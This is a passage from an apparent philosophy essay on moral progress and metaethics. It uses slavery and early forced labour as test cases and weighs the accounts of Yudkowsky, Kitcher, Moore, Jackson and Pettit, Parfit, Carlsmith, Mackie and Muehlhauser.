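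This explains how moral progress can have a direction without a goal that exists apart from people. It also means that progress depends on what the standard contained at the start. If nothing in an ancient slaveholder's standard could have led him to condemn slavery, condemning it would have been progress by our standard but not by his. Whether we share a moral frame of reference with the ancient Greeks depends on what would have persuaded them, so Yudkowsky can't establish that we do by defining progress as change within the frame.

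One commenter found some evidence for Yudkowsky's view in Greek literature. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature. Euripides' play *The Trojan Women* is about the women of a defeated city waiting to learn which Greek will own them. The commenter took this to show that the Greeks felt guilty about slavery and had no consistent principle in favour of it that we lack. Someone who defends slavery with a false claim about slaves seems to concede that it needs defending. Sauer's view that people have always shared their most basic values also supports Yudkowsky, but sharing values such as loyalty and fairness didn't stop people from keeping slaves.

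Another commenter found it preposterous to claim that Roman soldiers accepted slavery because they didn't understand how much slaves suffered. Ancient armies enslaved the people they defeated, so a soldier knew it could happen to him. He could dread it for himself and still see nothing wrong with doing it to others. He wasn't missing any facts about slavery, and we don't know whether he would have listened to the argument that what is bad for him is bad for other people too.

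In 379 the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery altogether, although every large civilisation on record had practised it. St Paul had gone only as far as sending a runaway back to his owner and asking the owner to receive him as a brother. Gregory's example shows that someone could reach the modern verdict from ancient beliefs alone. But Christians kept slaves for well over a thousand more years, so his argument evidently didn't move most people who could have heard it.

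Yudkowsky could reply that self-interest or bad theology prevented the ancient Greeks from seeing what their own moral standard implied about slavery. That is plausible for slaveholders. But if he treats every failure to be persuaded as an error, nothing could count as evidence that the Greeks had a different standard. He would do better to predict how ancient people who did not benefit from slavery would have responded to arguments against it, although we have few records of what such people thought.

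### Approaching an ideal that nobody has seen

For a defender of idealised preferences, abolition was progress if it brought people closer to what they would want in ideal conditions. *Value evolution*, a forum post about extrapolated volition, explains why this view is appealing. Morality seems to have improved, and a natural explanation is that people have become better informed and revised their values accordingly. They would then be approaching reflective equilibrium, where a person's principles and particular judgements fit together and further thought would change neither. Showing that better understanding caused the improvement requires different evidence from showing that morality has improved.

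Nobody can compare present values with the ideal ones directly, because nobody has been through the idealisation. We could instead ask whether better-informed and less biased people changed their minds first. Sauer describes such an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Over about 300 years, many societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest. Huemer thinks that a few unusually clear-headed people in each generation noticed that some common prejudice was arbitrary, and that they tended to have enough influence to persuade others. He offers this as evidence for objective moral facts, but a defender of idealised preferences could explain the same history as a change in what people want as their biases shrink.

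Sauer objects that people have been able to reason, and have argued against bias, for much longer than 300 years. Gregory, for instance, condemned slavery more than 1,400 years before Britain abolished it in most of its empire. Sauer prefers the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation that the medieval church's marriage rules broke up large kin networks, and people gradually became more individualistic and more willing to deal fairly with strangers. If this is correct, rules on cousin marriage may have done more to change people's values than any argument did. Their new values could still happen to be closer to the ideal, but we could no longer cite the change itself as evidence that people were approaching an ideal.

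People's starting values may also determine which values they would hold after idealisation. In a discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, one commenter imagined extrapolating the values of nineteenth-century slave owners alone. He didn't expect the result to permit slavery, because the owners' arguments for it were poor, but he said he wouldn't be hugely surprised if it did. If it did, then on an account based only on each group's own idealised preferences, abolition would be decline for the owners and progress for the slaves.

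We could extrapolate both groups' preferences together, but the result would depend on how we weighed the owners' wishes against the slaves'. Firth avoids this problem by making the ideal judge impartial, but then abolition counts as progress more because the judge is impartial than because the judge has information the owners lacked. Even a single group may have several sets of idealised preferences, since the order in which people hear arguments may change what they end up wanting, and abolition may be closer to some of these sets than to others.

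### When a reformer condemns her own society's rules

Gregory's sermon is awkward for the convention account. If "wrong" refers to the rules of the speaker's society, and his society's rules allowed slavery, then he spoke falsely when he condemned it, and the slaveholders who disagreed with him spoke truly. The same sentence became true centuries later, when the rules had changed. On this account, a reformer who condemns what her society's rules allow is always mistaken until those rules change, and a society that brought slavery back would be as correct in calling it permissible as it had been in calling it wrong.

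A convention theorist could say that Gregory was proposing a new rule rather than describing the existing ones. That fits what reformers are trying to do. But reformers usually argue that a rule should change because a practice is wrong, so they must think the practice is wrong before the rule changes.

A moral reformer might speak truly if her society's deeper commitments are incompatible with what its particular rules allow. Harman's account of morality as implicit agreement permits this, because a group's principles may have consequences that its members have missed. Gregory of Nyssa argued from his congregation's existing belief that God had made human beings in his own image, and concluded that nobody could own a human being. This also fits Moody-Adams's view that people mostly improve morally by understanding their old values better.

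People can remove a conflict between two commitments by giving up either one. A man who believes in human equality and owns slaves can become consistent by freeing them or by ceasing to believe in equality, as some American defenders of slavery did. Sauer points out that if people in our own group have moral standing because they can feel and reason, it will be hard to justify excluding outsiders, who can do the same. That is a good argument to put to someone who accepts this reason for moral standing, but a slaveholder could answer that his group's standing comes from ancestry. A convention theorist would then have to show that the agreement itself favours the capacity to feel and reason over ancestry.

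A second defence appeals to what moral rules are for. Sauer presents Philip Kitcher as holding that morality exists to remedy "altruism failures". Our ancestors lived in groups whose members cared about one another only to a limited extent. When that concern ran out, they fought, punished one another roughly and spent a long time making peace. Rules that got people to take account of one another's wants made life smoother, and new rules are progress if they do this better. On this view, Gregory could have spoken truly, because a rule that lets one man ignore another's wants almost completely permits a serious failure of altruism.

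Critics doubt that this function favours everyone who deserves protection. The philosopher Catherine Wilson notes that strictly fixed social roles, including slavery, may help hold a society together. Kitcher adds that morality should also widen the roles open to people, but Wilson thinks this looks like an afterthought. Sauer replies that flexible roles may have become useful once people lived in larger groups.

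Buchanan and Powell object that theories of this kind can't explain why we should care about those who have nothing to offer and can't threaten anyone, such as severely disabled people. Sauer answers that their relatives love them and will campaign on their behalf. This is a fair reply for a disabled child in a free family, but a slave's relatives may be slaves too. If the owners are strong enough to prevent any unrest, a society with slavery may run smoothly. Kitcher can still condemn slavery by counting the slaves' frustrated wants as failures of altruism, but then the function of the rules determines what is wrong, rather than what the society has settled on.

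The reformer could instead appeal to a wider group. A British abolitionist could condemn the rules of a Caribbean colony by the rules of Britain, but in 379 Gregory had no larger society that prohibited slavery. He would do better to count the slaves as members of his own society. If they had never accepted the rule permitting slavery, perhaps it was only something the owners enforced and never a convention of the whole society. But even if the society had never agreed to permit slavery, it would not follow that it had agreed to forbid it.

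Suarez holds that the truth of a moral sentence depends on the moral theory that the speaker's community accepts, but he also tries to compare the theories. He imagines a "diachronic" Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like Earth two hundred years ago. The claim that enslaving black people is always wrong is false by the inhabitants' theory and true by ours. Suarez says we can still prefer our theory, as physicists prefer Einstein's theory of gravity to Newton's, because it is simpler, fits better with what else we know, or takes account of new evidence.

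These criteria count against a theory that allows people to enslave only one race, since that exception is arbitrary and rests on false beliefs about biology. They count less against the rule that a victorious army may enslave anyone it captures, which is simple and needs no such beliefs. Suarez also admits in a footnote that the criteria might depend on context, and that he has no great answer to this.

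### A test for progress and drift

A sceptic may think that there is no moral progress to explain. Karnofsky (2022), in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, reports this objection from readers of an earlier essay that encouraged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after much more moral progress. The readers replied that future people will judge us harshly, just as we judge our ancestors, but that these changes in moral views are random, and that calling them progress is only judging the past by today's standards.

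Karnofsky doesn't accept this, although he doesn't think morality is objective either. By "moral progress" he means changes that the reader considers improvements because of better knowledge, better reasoning or some other good reason. He compares it to taste in art, which he considers subjective but worth cultivating. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress in this sense, and says that he simply disagrees deeply with those who see only random change. Karnofsky is right that progress differs from the passage of time. But a planter in 1800 could have used the same definition to call the spread of slavery progress, so it doesn't answer the charge of circularity.

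One commenter on his essay showed how random drift could look like progress. Suppose that a society's opinion on each of many questions moves one unit up or down at random every year. The average squared distance between its opinion on a question now and its opinion *k* years ago is *k*, so the typical distance is about √*k*, or 20 units for people 400 years ago, 10 for people 100 years ago, and 1 for people last year. Anyone who took their own society's opinions to be the truth would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to it, and would see their descendants moving away at the same rate if they could look ahead.

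The commenter, who didn't think moral change was random, worried that an unreliable process might produce some good changes. For example, if rich societies reward people for saying things that sound kind, kind-sounding ideas will spread whether or not they do any good. A useful test should therefore examine how people came to change their minds, as well as whether we like the result.

LessWrong's *Chronophone* describes a thought experiment in which an imaginary device sends advice to Archimedes. To keep people from passing on modern knowledge, the device sends the result of following their way of thinking in his time, instead of their words. If you tell him that women should have the vote because your culture considers this wise, he hears that he should install a very virtuous tyrant, because his own culture considers that wise.

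*Archimedes's Chronophone* applies the idea to slavery. We can easily invent arguments against slavery because we already know which conclusion we want. Someone in Archimedes's time who also reasoned backwards from an accepted conclusion would have argued for slavery.

So we can ask two questions about a method of changing one's mind. Would it have led people who held the earlier view to the later one, if nobody had told them the answer in advance? And would it lead people who hold the later view back, if they learned everything that could be said for the earlier view?

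| Would it lead people from the earlier view to the later one? | Would it lead people from the later view back? | Result by that method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Progress |
| No | Yes | Decline |
| Yes | Yes | Drift |
| No | No | Drift, unless the two groups have different standards |

Suppose the method is to learn how slaves live and imagine being one. This wouldn't have led abolitionists back to supporting slavery, since many of them knew slaveholders and had heard all their arguments. It did lead some slaveholders to condemn slavery. It is much less certain that it would have led Roman soldiers to do so, and if it wouldn't have, the last row gives the result for them.

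The test doesn't determine which methods of changing people's moral views are acceptable. A good enough brainwashing technique would turn everyone into a permanent abolitionist, or turn everyone into a slaveholder, so each account needs its own reason for excluding brainwashing. Yudkowsky would say that the people's starting standard doesn't allow it, a defender of idealised preferences would say that it doesn't improve the conditions in which people judge, and a convention theorist would say that it isn't reasoning from anything the group has agreed to.

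### Forced labour in the first states

Moral change can also be for the worse. According to Sauer, hunter-gatherers who survived infancy were fairly healthy and equal and had plenty of leisure. When the first states appeared, most of their subjects had to work long hours and hand over much of their harvest to a small ruling class. He thinks rulers often made people join by brute force, and that those who refused often died. He also finds it hard to see how later societies could have developed without this stage, so he leaves open whether it was worth it.

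Little evidence survives of what the labourers thought, but suppose that after ten generations most of them believed that serving the king was right. Foragers who learned what life in the state was like would probably not have agreed, since rulers had to use force to recruit them. Labourers who learned how their ancestors had lived might well have wanted to go back. By the method of learning the facts and imagining each life, the new belief was a decline. The medicine and schools that their distant descendants enjoyed don't change this, because nobody came to accept forced labour by learning about them.

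Yudkowsky can agree if the foragers' standard was enough like ours. Fear and habit changed what people approved of, and the foragers would have disowned those influences. He has more trouble if the change came in small steps. If argument led every generation to sincerely approve of working slightly harder than its parents did, his answer to Ord about Monday and Wednesday would imply that the whole sequence was progress.

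On Firth's account, forcing labourers to build the king's tomb was a moral decline if impartial observers would disapprove of it, as they surely would. On an account based on each person's own informed desires, it may be a decline for the labourers but not for the king, because he could know all about their lives and still want his tomb built.

The simple convention account gives the least satisfactory answer. It implies that once the state's rules required forced labour, it was true in that society that people ought to do it, and anyone who remembered the old rules and complained was mistaken. Harman could say that people who obey only from fear haven't agreed to anything, but after ten generations they may sincerely intend to obey. If they intend to only because they believe the king is a god, the reformer can still appeal to what they would intend if they knew he wasn't.

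Kitcher would probably give a mixed verdict on a king who stopped families from killing each other over old quarrels but then worked them to death building his tomb. The king would have remedied one failure of altruism and created another. Kitcher thinks progress is easier to judge for a single function of moral rules than for a whole society whose rules have several functions.

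## What "right" means, and why it should matter to anyone

Suppose a labourer building the king's tomb knows what his society's rules require, what he would want if he were better informed, and how human beings tend to judge forced labour. It seems he can still ask whether it is right to go on building. In 1903 Moore used questions like this to argue that nobody can define "good" in terms of any natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument works equally well for "right" and "ought".

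### Moore's argument

Let N be any natural property, such as producing the most pleasure.

1. Suppose that "right" means the same as "N".
2. Then "This act is N, but is it right?" means the same as "This act is N, but is it N?"
3. Nobody who understands the words can be in doubt about whether an act that is N is N.
4. But people who understand the words can be in doubt about whether an act that is N is right.
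5. So "right" does not mean "N".
6. So rightness is not the property N.

Moore applied the argument to a definition of "good" as what we desire to desire, much like the one Lewis later adopted. If "good" meant that, anyone who asked "Is it good to desire to desire this?" would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thought it obvious that nobody has anything so complicated in mind.

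All three accounts seem to leave a question of this kind open:

- Human cognition endorses keeping this promise, but is it right to keep it?
- Ruth would want to leave her father if she had read both books, but would it be right to leave him?
- Our rules require us to return a runaway slave, but is it right to return him?

The question about the slave is the most obviously open, because people have so often decided that their society's rules were wrong.

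The fourth step is less secure than it looks, because a correct definition need not be obvious. Someone who uses the word "circle" correctly may hesitate before agreeing that a circle is all the points in a plane at a given distance from a centre. If hesitation were enough to refute a definition, we could accept only trivial ones. Moore could reply that people stop hesitating about circles once they think it through, but keep hesitating about every definition of "right". This continued hesitation is some evidence against those definitions, though people may not have found the correct one yet.

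### Water and H2O

The last step assumes that two expressions with different meanings can't refer to the same property. But "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, even though people who understood the word "water" could once sensibly doubt that water was H2O.

Majors describes how a naturalist could in the same way identify rightness with a property such as maximising expected utility. The naturalist would argue that this identity best explains various things we observe, without claiming that "right" means "maximises expected utility". Boyd's causal account works like this. So do the weaker versions of all three accounts, which claim only that cognition, idealised preferences or conventions fix what "right" refers to. The open question argument does not refute any of them.

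But the example of water doesn't support any of them either. Chemists could split water into hydrogen and oxygen and weigh the results. It is much less clear how two philosophers who identify rightness with different properties could find out which of them is correct.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that such comparisons with science were misleading. Before physicists explained heat, people already thought of it as whatever property makes solids melt and liquids boil. Physicists filled the gap in this concept by discovering which property that was. Parfit denied that the concept of rightness has such a gap. We might discover that an act is right because it saves lives, but saving lives would then be what makes the act right, which is different from being right.

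### Two names for one computation

Yudkowsky replies to Moore at the end of *The Meaning of Right* by taking the question "Why is it good to be happy?" and replacing "good" with what it stands for. The question becomes something like "Why does happiness match a list that includes happiness, survival, justice and individuality?" He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, which, unlike asking why 2 + 2 = 4, leaves nothing to work out.

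We could also ask why the whole list is right. Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" are two pointers to the same computation. (In programming, a pointer is a stored address that tells a program where to find something.) If we could replace both expressions with the computation they refer to, we would get "A = A". It doesn't look that way to us because nobody can write out the computation in full.

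This explains well why short definitions fail. If someone says that "good" means "pleasant", we still consider justice and freedom when we judge what is good, so we go on wondering whether pleasant things are good. The explanation also predicts that the full definition would seem just as open to question to anyone who couldn't recognise it.

One commenter objected that when Yudkowsky talks to someone else, the other person's "right" refers to that person's own function, which may differ from Yudkowsky's. The sentence would then mean "A = B", which might be false.

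Robin Hanson asked what Yudkowsky meant by arguments that would "sway" us. If he meant arguments that would sway us to act, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If he meant arguments that would only sway us to agree that an act is "moral", we still need to know what we would be agreeing to. Another commenter expected the two kinds of argument to coincide, since it would be very uncomfortable to accept an infinitely wise argument for doing something and then not do it. Even if they do, we would still not know what the argument's conclusion means.

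A critic elsewhere on LessWrong said that he saw nothing compelling in what his brain happened to label moral. He said he could regard those labels as despicable leftovers from evolution and override them as far as he was able. When someone asked what he would override them with, if not his brain, he answered that he would use another part of it.

The joke is fair, because anyone who criticises a moral standard must use some standard to do it. Yudkowsky also builds self-criticism into the computation, so a man who decides that his disgust at interracial marriage is no reason to oppose it is still using his sense of right. But the critic wanted to know why this part of his brain should overrule the others. Yudkowsky says that he would try to save lives even if there were no morality, but that gives the critic no reason to care about saving lives too.

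### Moral functionalism

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) defend a theory on which the meaning of "right" does leave open which property the word refers to. They model it on a theory of words for mental states, on which "pain" gets its meaning from its place in our everyday beliefs about minds, such as that injuries cause pain and that people in pain want it to stop. Moral words likewise get their meanings from their places in "folk morality", our shared network of moral beliefs. An act is right if it has the property that plays the "right" role in that network.

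In his earlier work, Jackson sorted these beliefs into three groups. Some connect ordinary facts with moral ones, such as the belief that it is wrong to kill people for fun. Others connect moral ideas with one another, such as the belief that if you have a right to something, other people ought not to take it. The rest connect moral judgements with behaviour, such as the belief that people who think they ought to do something are usually motivated to do it.

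It may seem circular to define moral words by beliefs that contain moral words. Functionalists avoid this by defining all the words at once. Suppose we wrote out folk morality as one enormous sentence:

*M(right, wrong, fair, …)*

We then replace each moral word with a variable:

*M(x, y, z, …)*

An act is right if exactly one set of properties makes the second sentence true, and the act has the property that replaces *x*. Detectives could identify a gang in the same way. Suppose they know only that the driver is the lookout's sister, the lookout once shared a cell with the safecracker, and the safecracker taught the driver to pick locks. These clues describe each criminal in terms of the others, but if only three people in town fit the whole description, the detectives have found all three.

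On this theory, "It has the property that fills the role, but is it right?" is a closed question. It can still seem open because nobody has written out folk morality and people are still revising it. Van Roojen (1995) explains in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit* that Jackson and Pettit also wanted their theory to show how a moral belief could be more than accidentally connected with motivation. They can do this by making the connection part of the role.

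None of the three sources fits the role perfectly. Social convention fits poorly because most people believe that a whole society can be wrong. Idealised preferences, or what each of us would want under ideal conditions, allow for that mistake and are closely connected with motivation. But if these preferences differ between people, this account conflicts with the belief that an abolitionist and a slaveholder can't both be right. The standard in human cognition fits our verdicts best, since we use it to reach them, but a psychopath could know what it requires and not care.

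A property of acts, such as saving lives or treating people fairly, should fill the role, so human cognition, idealised preferences and social convention probably don't. Human cognition and social teaching help to explain why we have the beliefs that define the role, and idealisation describes how those beliefs might improve. If so, the three accounts are compatible with functionalism and with one another, but only as accounts of where the role came from and how it might change.

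Perhaps nothing fills the role, because our moral beliefs conflict too badly or because one of the essential ones is false. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, Jackson and Pettit hold that people who call an act right or fair express beliefs, but allow that these beliefs may be massively mistaken.

### Why "I would think I ought" is not enough

Someone who has found out what "right" refers to may still want to know why she should do what is right. By contrast, a thirsty person who learns that water is H2O doesn't need a further reason to drink it.

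*A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a forum post from 2011, argues that "I ought to do this" does not mean that I would think I ought to do it if I were cleverer or better informed. Suppose Ruth asks whether she ought to leave her father, and a friend tells her that she would think so after reading two more books. The friend has predicted what Ruth would believe, but Ruth wanted to know whether that belief would be true.

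The prediction might still be useful as evidence. If Ruth trusts the books and her own judgement, she can infer that there is probably some reason to leave. But she is then treating her future belief as a sign of something else, much as Enoch thinks we charge a watch's battery because we treat its reading as a sign of the time. If her future beliefs only determine what her "ought" refers to, the complaint about meaning fails, but Ruth may still wonder why her later opinion should settle what she does now.

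Parfit thought no account of this kind could succeed. He held that we can't explain the concept of a reason in other words, any more than we can explain the concept of time or possibility. We can only convey it by getting people to think thoughts that use it, such as that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. Suppose a man knows he will be in agony next week and has no desire to avoid it, even after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. If reasons depend on informed desires, he has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thought the man obviously has one, and concluded that facts about reasons are of a different kind from facts about what anyone wants, thinks or has agreed to.

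One critic replied that this leaves the concept almost empty. If we know only that such reasons make some acts the thing to do, then for all we know there is a reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Parfit could answer that we also know we have reason to avoid agony, but then he has to explain how we know it.

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this is very difficult, because natural selection strongly influenced what people value. If that influence was unrelated to independent facts about reasons, our values could match those facts only by an extraordinary coincidence. If natural selection instead favoured people who could detect such facts, we should need to mention the facts to explain our values. But a simpler explanation is that people who avoided injury and cared for their children left more descendants. Street's argument doesn't show that Parfit's facts don't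 exist, but it makes it hard to see why we should trust our beliefs about them.

### Moral facts that nobody could care about

Moral facts that do not depend on us might have nothing to do with anything we care about. Carlsmith imagines philosophers proving that the most important thing anyone can do is make helium. People check the proof and find no mistake, but they still can't see anything good about helium. Some dutifully start making it anyway. By hypothesis, they aren't missing any information.

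Carlsmith distinguishes three views by whether they allow this.

| View | Does what you should do depend on what you care about now? | Would complete understanding make you want to do it? | What should the paperclip machine do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | Not necessarily | Whatever the independent facts require |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Whatever the independent facts require |
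| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | Make paperclips |

Only externalist realism allows the helium case. Carlsmith finds internalist realism the most appealing, but he can't see how learning a fact could give new motives to someone who cared about nothing connected with it. Internalist anti-realism is close to the idealised-preference account. It guarantees that what you should do will appeal to you once you understand it, but it provides no independent standard by which the paperclip machine is mistaken.

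Carlsmith says the possibility of alienation matters more to him than whether moral facts are independent of us. He imagines waking up after death in a cage in hell, where guards tell him his punishment is just and he should not try to escape. On both internalist views, if he really should stay, he would agree once he understood why. On externalist realism, he might understand everything and still see no reason to stay. A Christian commenter replied that he would then conclude his motives were faulty and try to repair them. Carlsmith thought this answer reasonable, but found it strange that someone could understand everything and still be unable to see what was good about helium.

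The convention account also allows alienation. A reformer may fully understand her society's rules and not care about them. If she asks why she should obey, a convention theorist may have as little to tell her as Hume had for his sensible knave. Externalist realists can at least say that she would be ignoring something that matters regardless of what anyone has agreed.

In an essay on the writer C. S. Lewis, Carlsmith considers the authority that moral facts might give us over other people. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on something he thinks binds them both. If he only finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is, according to Lewis, like a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that without objective values, anyone who shapes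 other people's values is a tyrant.

Carlsmith thinks that Lewis doesn't take the possibility that there are no objective values seriously enough. But he accepts that realism offers a kind of authority that is harder to get from other views. An abolitionist who forces a planter to free his slaves would like to say that she is holding him to a standard that applies equally to her. If the standard comes only from her own idealised preferences, he can reply that she is imposing her will on him. She may be right to do it anyway, since leaving the slaves in slavery lets the planter impose his will on them.

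### Error theory as the verdict

Error theory is correct if moral words imply an authority that nothing has. In his best-known argument for the theory, published in 1977, Mackie said that when people call an act wrong, they mean there is a reason not to do it that holds whatever anyone wants. He argued that a fact that provided such a reason would be utterly unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. He concluded that no such facts exist.

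Someone who accepts the second step can still reject the first. In the terms of moral functionalism, the question is whether this kind of authority is an essential part of the role of "right", or whether a property without it could fit well enough. If the authority is essential, "wrong" is more like "witch", since people who gave up believing in magic concluded that there had never been any witches. If it isn't, "wrong" is more like "simultaneous", which people went on calling events after Einstein showed that simultaneity depends on the frame of reference.

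David Lewis thought that whether a philosopher says there are no values, or says that values are not quite what some of us thought, is mainly a matter of temperament. He preferred the second, calmer answer. The philosopher Richard Joyce agrees that neither side need be making a mistake, and thinks that each can learn something by adopting the other's way of speaking. The survey answers about Pentars suggest that many people don't think moral claims hold for every possible mind. But nobody asked the participants whether they would still call murder wrong if they were sure that a Pentar had no reason to avoid it.

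Error theory is also hard to confine to morality. If no fact can give us a reason to act regardless of what we want, perhaps no fact can give us such a reason to believe anything. Nobody would then have that kind of reason to believe error theory. Error theorists can reply that they believe it by standards of reasoning that they and their critics already accept, and that they need nothing more. But defenders of any of the three accounts can say the same about moral standards.

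### Letting different speakers mean different things

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser (2011) suggests that people have been looking for a single answer to what "right" means when there are several. Similarly, a tree that falls in a forest with nobody to hear it makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's mind, and once we have said which we mean, there is nothing left to argue about.

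He treats moral words the same way, imagining an "austere metaethicist" who refuses to answer a moral question until the speaker defines its terms. The writer Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism is better than a northern European welfare state, defining "better" as whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The metaethicist answers that the evidence favours the welfare state. The theologian William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, defining "ought" as "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". The metaethicist, who thinks there is no such God, replies that this definition doesn't correspond to anything real.

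On this approach, if Harris has told us what he means by "good", it makes no sense to ask him Moore's question of whether maximising well-being is good in that sense. For people who haven't stipulated a meaning, Muehlhauser answers, much like Yudkowsky, that what they mean is too complicated for any short definition to capture.

A commenter objected that the austere metaethicist was missing the point, because people often argue usefully about whether something is moral, and sometimes change their minds, without defining the word or changing what they mean by it. His example was the growing opposition to slavery in the nineteenth century. He also thought that defining "better" in terms of "well-being" did not help much, since people disagree about what makes a life go well. Muehlhauser replied that he had left out a definition of well-being only to save space, and that defining terms first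 would greatly improve moral conversations.

Another commenter explained such arguments by supposing that people's values partly overlap. Opponents of abortion, for example, often argue that an embryo is a distinct human organism. This may persuade someone who already values all human organisms highly, but not someone who values only sentient ones that highly. The first commenter agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of arguments about music.

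Pluralism makes it too easy for moral claims to be true. A planter could say that by "right" he means "tends to preserve the plantation system", and that returning runaway slaves is therefore right. The austere metaethicist would have to agree that returning them is right in the planter's sense, and an abolitionist couldn't say the planter had chosen the wrong definition, as long as it referred to something real.

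Moore had warned about this in 1903. He imagined one man who defines a triangle as a circle and another who defines it as a straight line. The second man can prove that a straight line is not a circle, but the first can agree and go on calling triangles circles. Moore thought the same thing happens when one philosopher defines "good" as pleasure and another defines it as the object of desire. If each is only reporting how he uses the word, they are no longer discussing what is good.

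Muehlhauser knew that many people who ask what is right can't yet define it. He promised a further kind of metaethics, which he called "empathic", to help them work out what they mean by studying the mental processes behind their questions. In *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, Muehlhauser (2017) says he never wrote the posts on this method, and summarises some initial thoughts instead. Until the method is developed, someone who asks the austere metaethicist how to do what is right, but isn't sure what she means by "right", won't get an answer.
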